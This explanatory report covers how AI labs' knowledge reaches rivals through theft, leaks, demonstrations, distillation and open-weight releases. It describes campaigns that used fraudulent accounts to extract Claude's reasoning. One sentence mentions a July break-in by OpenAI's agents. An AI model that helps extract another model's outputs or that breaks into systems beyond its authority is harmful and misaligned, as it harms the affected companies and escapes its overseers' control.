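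On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too light for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort". MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that both sides are appealing, Ding to overturn his conviction and the Justice Department to restore the espionage counts.

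On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department says MiraclePlus provided Zhisuan's seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. On 20 October China's commerce ministry protested that none of the country's progress in AI came from stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

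Ding took documents describing the design of a supercomputer, knowledge that is hard to pass on in conversation. He kept taking files for a year without being stopped, which reflects poorly on security at a company with Google's resources. The theft's effect on Google's lead is much less clear. The convictions rest on the taking of the files, and the prosecution did not have to prove that Zhisuan ever built a comparable machine. A start-up would also have needed thousands of advanced chips to use most of what the files contained.

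### How long secrets last

Court cases show individual leaks but not how long knowledge usually takes to leak. The economist Edwin Mansfield measured this in other industries in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), using data from 100 American manufacturing companies. Rivals generally learned of a company's decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew how a new product worked within about a year of its development. The information travelled with staff who changed jobs, in talk among engineers and through suppliers and customers. Rivals also read patent applications and took products apart.

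Mansfield found that processes leaked more slowly than products. A training method is a process, since customers see only the finished model, so his results suggest that it should stay secret longer than a feature users can observe. However, the companies he studied made physical goods around 1980, and few had nearby rivals who could quickly hire their engineers.

Buck's AI example is OpenAI's early work on reasoning, known inside the company as Q*, which existed by November 2023. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 and its method in January 2025. At least 14 months passed between OpenAI's discovery and the publication of a working method, which is close to Mansfield's range. Other labs may have had the method earlier without saying so. Buck also heard that OpenAI had been secretive while wrongly assuming that its competitors already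 knew about the work.

In another of his examples, the lead was much shorter. DeepMind published its Chinchilla scaling laws in 2022, showing that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text for the compute they used. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this, though he doesn't say whether they had heard it or worked it out. Either way, DeepMind had little lead over those two labs, even though the public learned of the result later.

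### How much insiders know

Buck's main claim is that working inside a frontier lab gives less knowledge than outsiders imagine. He asks how far into the future he would have to see, as an outsider, to learn as much as he would from working at such a company. He guesses 2.5 months, and says the median answer from company staff he has asked was similar.

He thinks staff's largest advantage over outsiders is in knowing how labs train models to behave safely and how the organisations work, and that their advantage in algorithms has been the least important. He argues that closed labs can't have many decisive secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones even though their developers have less compute and worse data. Labs also release models soon after finishing them. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months after pre-training, but competition now strongly discourages such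 a wait.

This estimate is only a limited guide to leads. Buck measures information that helps him make AI safer, and a recipe worth billions to a competitor could be useless for that purpose. He is also unusually well informed, since he hears rumours and talks to lab researchers all the time. The 2.5 months is what remains secret after those leaks, so insiders know so little more partly because they talk. Finally, he notes that developers of open-weight models have probably trained them heavily on the outputs of closed ones. The models' scores may therefore overstate how good the developers' own algorithms are.

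Both estimates can be roughly converted into compute. If better algorithms triple the effect of a given amount of compute each year, 2.5 months of progress is equivalent to having about 26% more compute, and Mansfield's 12 to 18 months to having three to five times as much. A rival with more chips could easily make up the first difference, but could make up the second only at great expense. Buck expects the inside advantage to shrink for now but to grow later if AI starts to speed up a lab's own research. A company that felt sure of its lead could delay its releases, and the gossip might stop.

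### Skill that moves only with the person

Some knowledge does not leak through talk or documents because nobody has been able to write it down. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, describes British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser in the early 1970s. The design had been published, but none of the groups he studied got a laser working from written sources alone. The groups that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one.

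Large training runs probably involve similar skill. An engineer who has watched many runs learns which odd jumps in the loss will pass and which mean the run is failing. A rival can get that judgement by hiring the engineer or by paying for its own failed runs.

Tacit skill is protected from gossip and, to some extent, from theft, but rivals can still get it by hiring a lab's staff. Californian law also protects it less than any other part of a lab's knowledge, because courts usually treat a person's judgement and experience as their own. A lab that keeps its senior staff may therefore keep more of its lead than one that guards its documents well but loses those staff.

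### What strict compartments would cost

A lab can also reduce the number of people who know each secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for insights, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last, and make this compartmentalization the main principle from the second level up.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | What changes for researchers |
|---|---|---|
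| 1 | an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | very little |
| 2 | a skilled individual with several weeks and $10,000 | managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | criminal groups with $1 million, and the lab's own disloyal staff | formal compartments with code names, closer monitoring, no personal devices |
| 4 | most operations by leading state agencies, with 100 people and $10 million | two-person approval for the most sensitive material, limits on travel and remote work, review of publications |
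| 5 | top-priority operations by the strongest states, with 1,000 people and $1 billion | no remote work, isolated buildings, possibly living on site |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that the labs' protection was far too weak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it likely that many developers already have, or should want, the first two levels of protection. The system can usually handle a disloyal employee only once it reaches level 3, where researchers start to notice the restrictions.

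In an invented example, a researcher who chooses training data wants to know how well a secret recipe works with different mixtures of text. In a lab without compartments, she asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the team in charge of the recipe sends her a summary instead. At level 3, a cleared researcher removes the sensitive details first, and the system logs the transfer. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office, two researchers write the summary together, a security officer checks it, and staff hand it over on a physical device.

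Most of that delay affects the exchanges that make research fast. The researcher can't ask a follow-up question in the corridor, and the recipe team can't notice that her data would suit a different version of the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not quantify the loss. Their experts agreed that the strictest measures are expensive but disagreed about whether they are worth it, which depends on the value of the secrets. The workshop did not try to estimate that value.

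If strict compartments slowed a lab's research by, say, a fifth, the lab would lose about 2.4 months of progress every year, almost exactly what Buck thinks an insider's knowledge is worth. Such compartments would be worthwhile only if they kept rivals from learning something much more valuable than ordinary inside information, such as an advance as important as the transformer, or if the slowdown were much smaller.

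## What a released model reveals to rivals

A lab can protect its code and retain its staff, but it has to let customers use its models to earn money from them. Rivals learn what a new model can do from the announcement alone. Once the model is on sale, they can also measure its speed, study its price and save its answers as training data.

### Knowing that something works

A lab that demonstrates a new ability also shows its rivals which research is worth paying for. Suppose a rival has five ideas for improving its models, only one of them works, and each costs $20 million to test. On average it will spend $60 million on three tests to find the one that works. If another lab's product reveals which one works, the rival spends only $20 million. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did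 it in 1954.

Epoch AI's example from science is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind showed its results at a competition in late 2020 but published the full method only in July 2021. In between, outsiders knew the outline, including that the program used attention and predicted a protein's structure in a single system, but not the exact architecture or the training techniques. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold from that outline and published it on the same day as DeepMind's paper. On a measure of how well the predicted shapes match the real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. A university group therefore came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy in seven months using only the demonstration and a rough description, but didn't match it.

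### From o1 to R1 and Kimi k1.5

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that the full o1 model solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12%. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the chain of thought, the working that the model writes before it answers, and that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think. It printed a few complete chains of thought but did not describe the training algorithm, the data or the amount of compute.

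A specialist at a rival lab could learn from OpenAI's o1 announcement which technique it had used, which stage of training to spend money on, and that the gains had apparently not yet levelled off. About 130 days later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 and its method. Moonshot's reasoning model Kimi k1.5 appeared at almost the same time (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor*, 21 January 2025).

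| Model | Published | AIME 2024 score | What the developer disclosed about the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 45% | that it used reinforcement learning on the chain of thought |
| o1 | scores in September 2024 | 74% | the same |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 80% | method, settings and weights |
| Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | 78% | method |

The two Chinese labs may have copied OpenAI or reached the same result independently. Moonshot's paper *Kimi k1.5* (2025) cites OpenAI for the idea of training chains of thought with reinforcement learning, and adds that earlier published work had not produced competitive results. So the idea was already public, but OpenAI was the first to show that it worked at scale.

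The methods look like the labs' own work. DeepSeek's researchers had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Moonshot used a different algorithm that turned out to be closely related. Like GRPO, it compares each answer's reward with the group average and needs no second network, but it doesn't divide the difference by the standard deviation. When 4 of 16 answers are right, each right one gets +0.75, compared with +1.7 under GRPO.

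The two recipes otherwise differ. Moonshot began with a small set of worked solutions, threw out questions whose answers a model could guess within eight tries without reasoning, and gave shorter correct answers a higher reward. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero without worked solutions and let its answers grow longer. Moonshot considered tree search, in which a program explores many partial solutions and a second model judges which to continue, but chose to train the model to explore and correct itself within one long piece of writing.

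DeepSeek may also have benefited from OpenAI's models unintentionally. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages in the pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. The paper says DeepSeek did not include such text on purpose. The researchers also think that reinforcement learning worked because pre-training had already taught the model to produce plausible solutions, from which the training could pick out the good ones. However, the web pages would have contained few or none of o1's chains of thought, because OpenAI hid them.

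Building a reasoning model from nothing in 130 days is hard, so both labs had probably started before September 2024, perhaps prompted by rumours about OpenAI's Q*. Epoch AI's writer also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the result about two weeks after the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must have been close already. Rivals most likely learned from OpenAI's demonstration where to put their effort, and worked out most of the method themselves. OpenAI could have delayed them by announcing nothing, but then it would have had no product to sell.

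### Clues in speed, price and style

Rivals can sometimes estimate a closed model's size from how fast it runs. To produce a token, a chip has to read every weight that the model uses for that token, so

tokens per second for one user ≤ data the chip can read per second / size of the weights in use

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. At one byte each, these fill 37 gigabytes, so a chip that reads 3,000 gigabytes a second could produce at most about 81 tokens a second for one user. A rival can reverse this calculation to infer the size of the weights used per token from a model's speed.

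A rival can estimate a model's size from its speed only roughly, because labs spread a model over many chips and use other methods to speed it up. Comparing two models from the same company works better. Judging by speed, Epoch AI considers it plausible that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Yet in head-to-head comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. A rival can conclude that a much smaller model can come close on everyday questions, although small models do worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

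Prices give weaker clues, since a price is a rough upper limit on the cost of running a model only if the company isn't selling at a loss. Bills for reasoning models are more informative. Willison complains in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that OpenAI charged users for o1's reasoning tokens without showing them. The bill still shows how many tokens the model used on a problem, so a rival can estimate how much more thinking a hard question takes than an easy one.

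A model's style can reveal whose answers it learned from. Some analysts compare the words and phrases that different models use unusually often, a method known as "slop forensics". According to Epoch AI, these patterns suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence. Similar phrases can also come from web pages full of chatbot text, as DeepSeek's account of its own data illustrates.

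### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer collects many questions, has a strong model (the teacher) answer them, and trains its own model (the student) to predict those answers token by token. In the original version, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 97% and "Sydney" 2%, and the student learns both numbers. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal all these probabilities, so a rival has to train on the text alone, which contains only "Canberra".

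How much a student model learns depends on how much of the teacher's reasoning it sees. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Meta model, with about 3 billion weights, on material from three commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It then tested the small model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

| What the small model trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
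|---|---|---|
| nothing extra | 1% | 1% |
| questions and answers only | 3% | 11% |
| reasoning from the commercial models | 52% to 55% | 12% to 16% |

The reasoning helped enormously on the easy problems but added only one to five points on the hard ones. The small model still benefited from summaries of the reasoning, though less than from the full version, and it generally learned least from final answers alone.

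Labs hide their models' reasoning partly to keep rivals from training on it. OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for not showing o1's raw chain of thought, along with user experience and its wish to monitor the model's unedited thinking for signs of manipulation. It gave users a model-written summary instead and admitted that the decision had disadvantages. Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning but soon began hiding it, probably for fear of distillation, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects article by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the fully open model Olmo 3. Some well-known early research on reasoning had relied on Gemini's visible reasoning, so hiding it also hurt academics.

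A student model also needs enough weights to store the teacher's knowledge. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family using about 800,000 examples. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, that is about 4 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in pre-training.

| Model | Weights in use | AIME | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 80% | 72% |
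| distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 73% | 62% |
| distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 56% | 49% |
| distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 29% | 34% |

For comparison, Moonshot's researchers report that an ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights scored 23% on the same AIME problems. The distilled models improved a great deal at mathematics, but the smaller ones fell well short of their teacher.

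### The accusations of 2026

After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models, and repeated the charge in a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China. On 23 February, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in breach of its terms of service.

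| Lab | Exchanges | Main skills that Anthropic says it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, using software tools, understanding images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, using software tools |

Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of trying to get Claude to reconstruct its reasoning, which a lab would want if the original reasoning is hidden. It also said it caught MiniMax's campaign to learn from Claude while the campaign was still running, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. If this is right, a rival can start learning from a new model within a day of its release.

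Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through technical data, which in some cases matched the public profiles of the labs' staff, and that other companies had seen the same behaviour. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these claims. It also has a commercial interest, because it competes with these labs, and it used the same post to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

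None of the three labs is widely known to have answered Anthropic's figures in detail. DeepSeek's statement about OpenAI-written web pages concerns only the pre-training data of an earlier model. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to a later accusation, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said the charges lacked evidence and called them a double standard, saying American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It also cited the very short time between American and Chinese releases as a sign of China's own ability, although fast copying could produce the same pattern.

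According to Asia Times, the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the later training of its model Inkling. But a short gap between releases doesn't prove that one company copied another. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* says nobody had suggested that GLM-5 borrowed from Claude.

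Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now share information about suspected distillation, even though they are fierce competitors. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told NPR (2026) that distinguishing unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", but that such sharing could help. A request for a careful data analysis looks harmless until it is seen alongside thousands of near-identical requests aimed at the same skill, and a lab may need other labs' information to see the whole pattern.

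In April, a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions for extracting American models, and the White House published a memorandum on the subject the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of an even larger campaign, of 28.8 million exchanges, according to Sahi's *US Treasury Warns Chinese AI Firms of Sanctions Over Covert Distillation Attacks*.

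Moonshot released its next large model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build it. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers if an examination of their models showed theft (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). He then wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, large-scale distillation (quoted in Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). The Entity List is a register of foreign organisations under American trade restrictions, and adding a Chinese lab to it would effectively cut off American access to the lab's models without a licence.

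Many American companies that use or sell open-weight models objected. The Japanese technology site @IT reports that by the end of that week 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting such models, including Google and OpenAI, which joined a day late. It also reports that labs usually treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service, because it is legally unclear whether copyright protects a model.

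There is good reason to doubt that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 is dated 9 June, only 37 days before Moonshot released K3. Developers use distilled answers near the start of the training that follows pre-training, usually with months of work still to come. Lambert therefore thinks, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that Fable 5 probably had no influence on K3 as a teacher. Moonshot could still have distilled older Claude models.

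### How much distillation helps

No published study seems to measure how many months distillation cuts from a follower's lag. A lab would have to train the same model with and without a rival model's answers and compare how long each attempt took to reach the same level. The companies that could run this test have little reason to publish the result, and those that accuse rivals of distilling their models don't know what else the rivals did.

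Epoch AI has made the most careful estimate of how much compute distillation saves, though it calls its own evidence patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests while training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation can make a lab's compute go several times as far, but not ten times, which is roughly the gap in compute between many Chinese labs and the American leaders. If better algorithms triple the effect of compute every year, a threefold gain from distillation would be worth about a year of progress. That probably overstates the time saved, because distilled models often do better on popular tests than on other work.

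Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, compared with 20 billion in the set of example answers used to train Olmo 3. That much text could noticeably improve a model, but he considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial even for its larger users, for two reasons. Answers from a strong model sometimes make the student worse, and the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. More importantly, reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance, and in that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, which a rival's answers can't replace. He thinks distillation helps most when a lab enters a field where it has little experience, such as advanced physics.

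The AI researcher Lambert reaches a similar conclusion in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). He argues that synthetic data from a frontier model gives a lab an efficient start in reasoning, but that Chinese labs would not slow down much without it. Lambert's experience building models makes his view useful, although he has a stake in open models and has used synthetic data himself. Anthropic attributes the Chinese labs' rapid progress "in significant part" to distillation, but does not offer a measurement.

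The sceptics have the better argument about the overall lag, because distillation doesn't replace some expensive stages of training. It probably saves months for a lab building a particular skill from scratch, such as using software tools, but it probably has less effect on the time needed to match a leading model overall.

### Restricting the best model to a few customers

A lab can avoid distillation by not selling its best model to the public. Anthropic came close to this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to a small group of trusted partner companies. It said the model could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it wanted the partners to fix their own flaws before hackers found them. Bloomberg's report, published in Ukrainian by iPress.ua as *Модель, яка "лякає"*, added that the restriction might also hinder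 distillation. Outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered to Anthropic, since the security reason would have been enough.

Restricting access to a model reduces a lab's sales, and with them some of the money for its next model. The lab also hears from fewer users, and customers have to trust its own account of the model. Bloomberg noted that most early reports on Mythos came from Anthropic and its partners. Anthropic gave up less than a lab with spare chips would, because Mythos needed a lot of computing power and the company was already struggling to meet demand for its other models. Lambert expects no leading lab to stop selling access through an API soon, because the business depends on it.

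A lab could keep its strongest model private and use it to train a smaller one for sale, as frontier labs already do with internal models. Rivals could still distil the smaller model, and if Lambert is right about teachers, it may be almost as useful to them as the strongest one. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting off access to the best American models would set Chinese labs back only temporarily. It would hurt independent labs most, while companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

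Restricting Mythos also did not hide what it could do. By announcing the model, Anthropic told every rival that a language model could find serious flaws in widely used software, and so that training for this skill was worth the money. OpenAI had apparently reached that conclusion already, because within days of the announcement Axios reported that the company was finishing its own product with advanced security skills, also for selected partners.

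## What rivals still share: open models, published methods, chips and suppliers

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a few partners, but some of its rivals let anyone download their best models. In July 2026 Moonshot released the 2.78 trillion weights of Kimi K3 and a 47-page report on how it built the model. Moonshot had used several methods that DeepSeek had published, and any other lab can now use both companies' work. Competing labs also buy chips from the same designers, rent computers from the same cloud companies and hire the same contractors to prepare data.

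### What Moonshot disclosed about Kimi K3

When Moonshot began selling access to K3 on 16 July, it had not disclosed the training data and methods, the licence, or how many weights the model uses for each token, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the weights and more technical detail by 27 July. The company released both, along with part of the software it had used to train the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

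| Component | What Moonshot released |
|---|---|
| Ideas | the architecture and the main training methods |
| Code | six repositories, including software for attention, for spreading the model over many chips and for training agents |
| Weights | all of them, under Moonshot's own licence |
| Training recipe | the order of the stages and many of the settings |
| Data | how the team collected it, but not the datasets |
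| Failed attempts | at least one, a way of processing images that made training unstable |

Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that nobody can rebuild K3 from scratch without the datasets. The code is easier to reuse. Diogenes / Oratis checked the six repositories for *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the release, and found that all have permissive licences. Two contain demonstration programs that K3 wrote, but the others include tools that Moonshot used in its own work.

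Some of the most useful details for a rival are small engineering fixes. Ordinary attention compares every word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. K3 replaces it in three of every four layers with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size. This partly restores the running summary that the transformer had dropped.

The summary gradually fades older words. To process many tokens at once, a chip has to divide by the accumulated fading, and the result could grow too large for the compact number format that the chip uses. In an earlier version, Moonshot had to run part of the calculation by a slower route. For K3, as Diogenes / Oratis explain, it limited the fading to a factor of e⁻⁵ per token. Over a block of 16 tokens, the largest possible result is then

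e⁵ˣ¹⁶ = e⁸⁰ ≈ 5.5 × 10³⁴

The format can hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the chip's fastest units can now do all of the work.

Another fix builds directly on DeepSeek's research. K3 and DeepSeek-V3 are both mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. K3 has 896 experts in each of these layers and uses 16 per token, so if the load were even, each expert would handle one token in 56. If the router sends too many tokens to some experts, the chips that hold them are overloaded while others sit idle.

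DeepSeek's solution for V3 was to add an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. During training, the program lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of idle ones by a fixed amount, so it reacts slowly when the load shifts. Moonshot calculates the bonus from the scores themselves. If *s* is an expert's score for a token and *α* is the score needed to be among the token's 16 experts, the program looks for the bonus *b* at which

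*s* + *b* > *α*

is true for one token in 56. If an expert is winning one token in 20, DeepSeek's method may take many steps to correct this, while Moonshot's estimates the whole correction at once. To do this cheaply, each chip counts how many of its scores fall into each of 1,000 ranges, and the system adds up the counts, according to *Kimi K3*. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* asks whether DeepSeek will now adopt the improved method in its next model.

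Moonshot claims in its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), that changes to the architecture, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, K2. If compute needs keep halving every eight months, that gain is worth about ten and a half months of progress, and K3 came out a year after K2. The gain is Moonshot's own measurement, but it suggests that a company can publish most of its methods and still improve at roughly the usual pace. The stock of published methods therefore keeps growing, although the leading American labs add much less to it than they once did.

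### Who publishes, and why

Moonshot admits that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A company behind the leaders loses less by publishing than they would, because customers who want the strongest model will go elsewhere even if the company keeps its methods secret. Publishing can also attract users who want to run and change a model themselves. However, K3 was popular even before Moonshot released the weights. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company paused new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand.

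Z.ai sells subscriptions to its GLM models and also releases their weights. When it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it argued that open models help people who defend computer systems, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Open models did so at least once, when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models refused to help because of their safeguards. Z.ai conceded that it can't control how people modify GLM-5.3 once the weights are public.

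DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, have gained many users by releasing weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Among models less than a year old at the end of that period, DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14% of downloads. Chinese developers together passed American ones for the first time, by 17.1% to 15.8%.

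Alibaba also rents out computing power, so it can earn money when customers run Qwen on its machines. Nvidia releases its own open-weight models, called Nemotron, and also profits from other companies' open models because people need chips to run them. In July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. When Meta released its open-weight model Muse Glimmer on 10 August, Mark Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models, the Hindustan Times reported. These commercial motives are partly guesses, since companies usually present openness as a service to research.

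Academic and non-profit groups have more reason to publish everything, because they want others to check and extend their work. If researchers can't see a model's training data, they can't tell whether it includes the test questions. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) therefore recommends models with published data, training code and intermediate versions, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM.

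The largest recent release of this kind comes from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models, unrelated to Moonshot's K2. The university released 380 intermediate versions, the logs of 58 training runs, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code that produced the data. Its team copied the layer sizes of three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and the basic design of its experts from DeepSeek, then also used experts in part of the attention calculation. The resulting model uses 4.7 billion weights per token and nearly matches an ordinary 32-billion-weight model that the team trained on the same data.

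The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion weights, and the team reports that it came first or second on most coding and agent tests against four open-weight models, including GLM-5.2. It scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, which tests how well models use software tools. But the comparison leaves out stronger open-weight models. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for that model, reports 73.0 for GLM-5.3 and 76.5 for Kimi K3 on the same test. Fully open models are now good enough for a lab to learn a lot from them, but they are still behind the best open-weight ones.

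The Marin project, which began at Stanford in 2024, also publishes its discussions and failed experiments, which companies rarely do. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), Marin was training a model with 535 billion weights in October 2026.

Closed labs can use all of this without giving anything back. They may gain little from it, though, because they may already have found the same methods or better ones. They probably gain most from methods that another lab has tested at large scale, since even a rich lab can't test every idea that way.

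### Signs that open releases tell less

Open-weight models have improved, but developers now disclose less about them. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in each week of their study, for a total of 2,875 different models that accounted for about half of all downloads. Trained annotators then recorded whether each model's developer had disclosed the training data.

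| Share of downloads | up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because some downloads fall into none of these groups. In 2025, models with undisclosed data overtook models with available data for the first time.

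Part of the fall comes from people downloading different kinds of models. Up to 2022, about three-quarters of downloads were of text encoders such as BERT, and the average downloaded model had 215 million weights. By 2025 the average had 20.8 billion, and people downloaded many more models that generate text. The table shows that people now use models they know less about, but it doesn't show that each developer has become more secretive.

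Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen of the most prominent recent model releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. Some lesser-known models do better, and Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code. Companies have good reasons to withhold the recipe, since it may be the hardest part for rivals to work out and a list of sources can invite copyright lawsuits.

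A lab can release a much better model and explain little about the improvement, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The model uses the same pre-trained model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all the gains to later training. Its score on Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. For a technical report, Z.ai refers readers to *GLM-5* (2026), which it published in February, six months before GLM-5.3. *GLM-5* describes slime, Z.ai's software for reinforcement learning, but it predates the training that produced the gains. SiliconANGLE reports a few newer details, such as an AI "judge" that checks whether practice tasks are solvable before the model trains on them.

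Licences are also becoming stricter for some flagship models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, according to Particle.news' *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.2 Open-Weight Model Trained on Huawei Chips*. GLM-5.3's licence is nearly the same, except for one clause with a threshold of $10 billion, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Moonshot put K3's code under permissive licences but its weights under a more restrictive one. These terms may protect sales, but they do little to stop rivals from learning, because a licence on the weights doesn't cover the ideas in the technical report.

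Labs can also release a model's weights after announcing the model. DeepSeek released R1's weights with the announcement, but Moonshot waited up to 11 days with K3, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights on 25 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes Z.ai's delay to cybersecurity risk, although waiting also gives a company a short period as the only seller. Two such delays are weak evidence of a trend, and they are short compared with the average lag of the best open-weight models.

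### Shared chips and clouds

Nvidia designs the chips that most labs use to train their models, while Google and Amazon design alternatives. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost all of these chips. The labs also rent computers from the same cloud companies. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, even though Google sells a competing model. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025 after years of relying mainly on Microsoft.

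Shared suppliers make rivals more alike. When Nvidia sells a faster chip, several labs can buy it, so no lab has that improvement to itself for long. Shared chips also make published methods easier to copy. Moonshot's software for Kimi Delta Attention uses the fast units on Nvidia's chips, so another lab with the same chips can run it with little extra work. A lab that trains on Google's or Huawei's chips would have to adapt it first.

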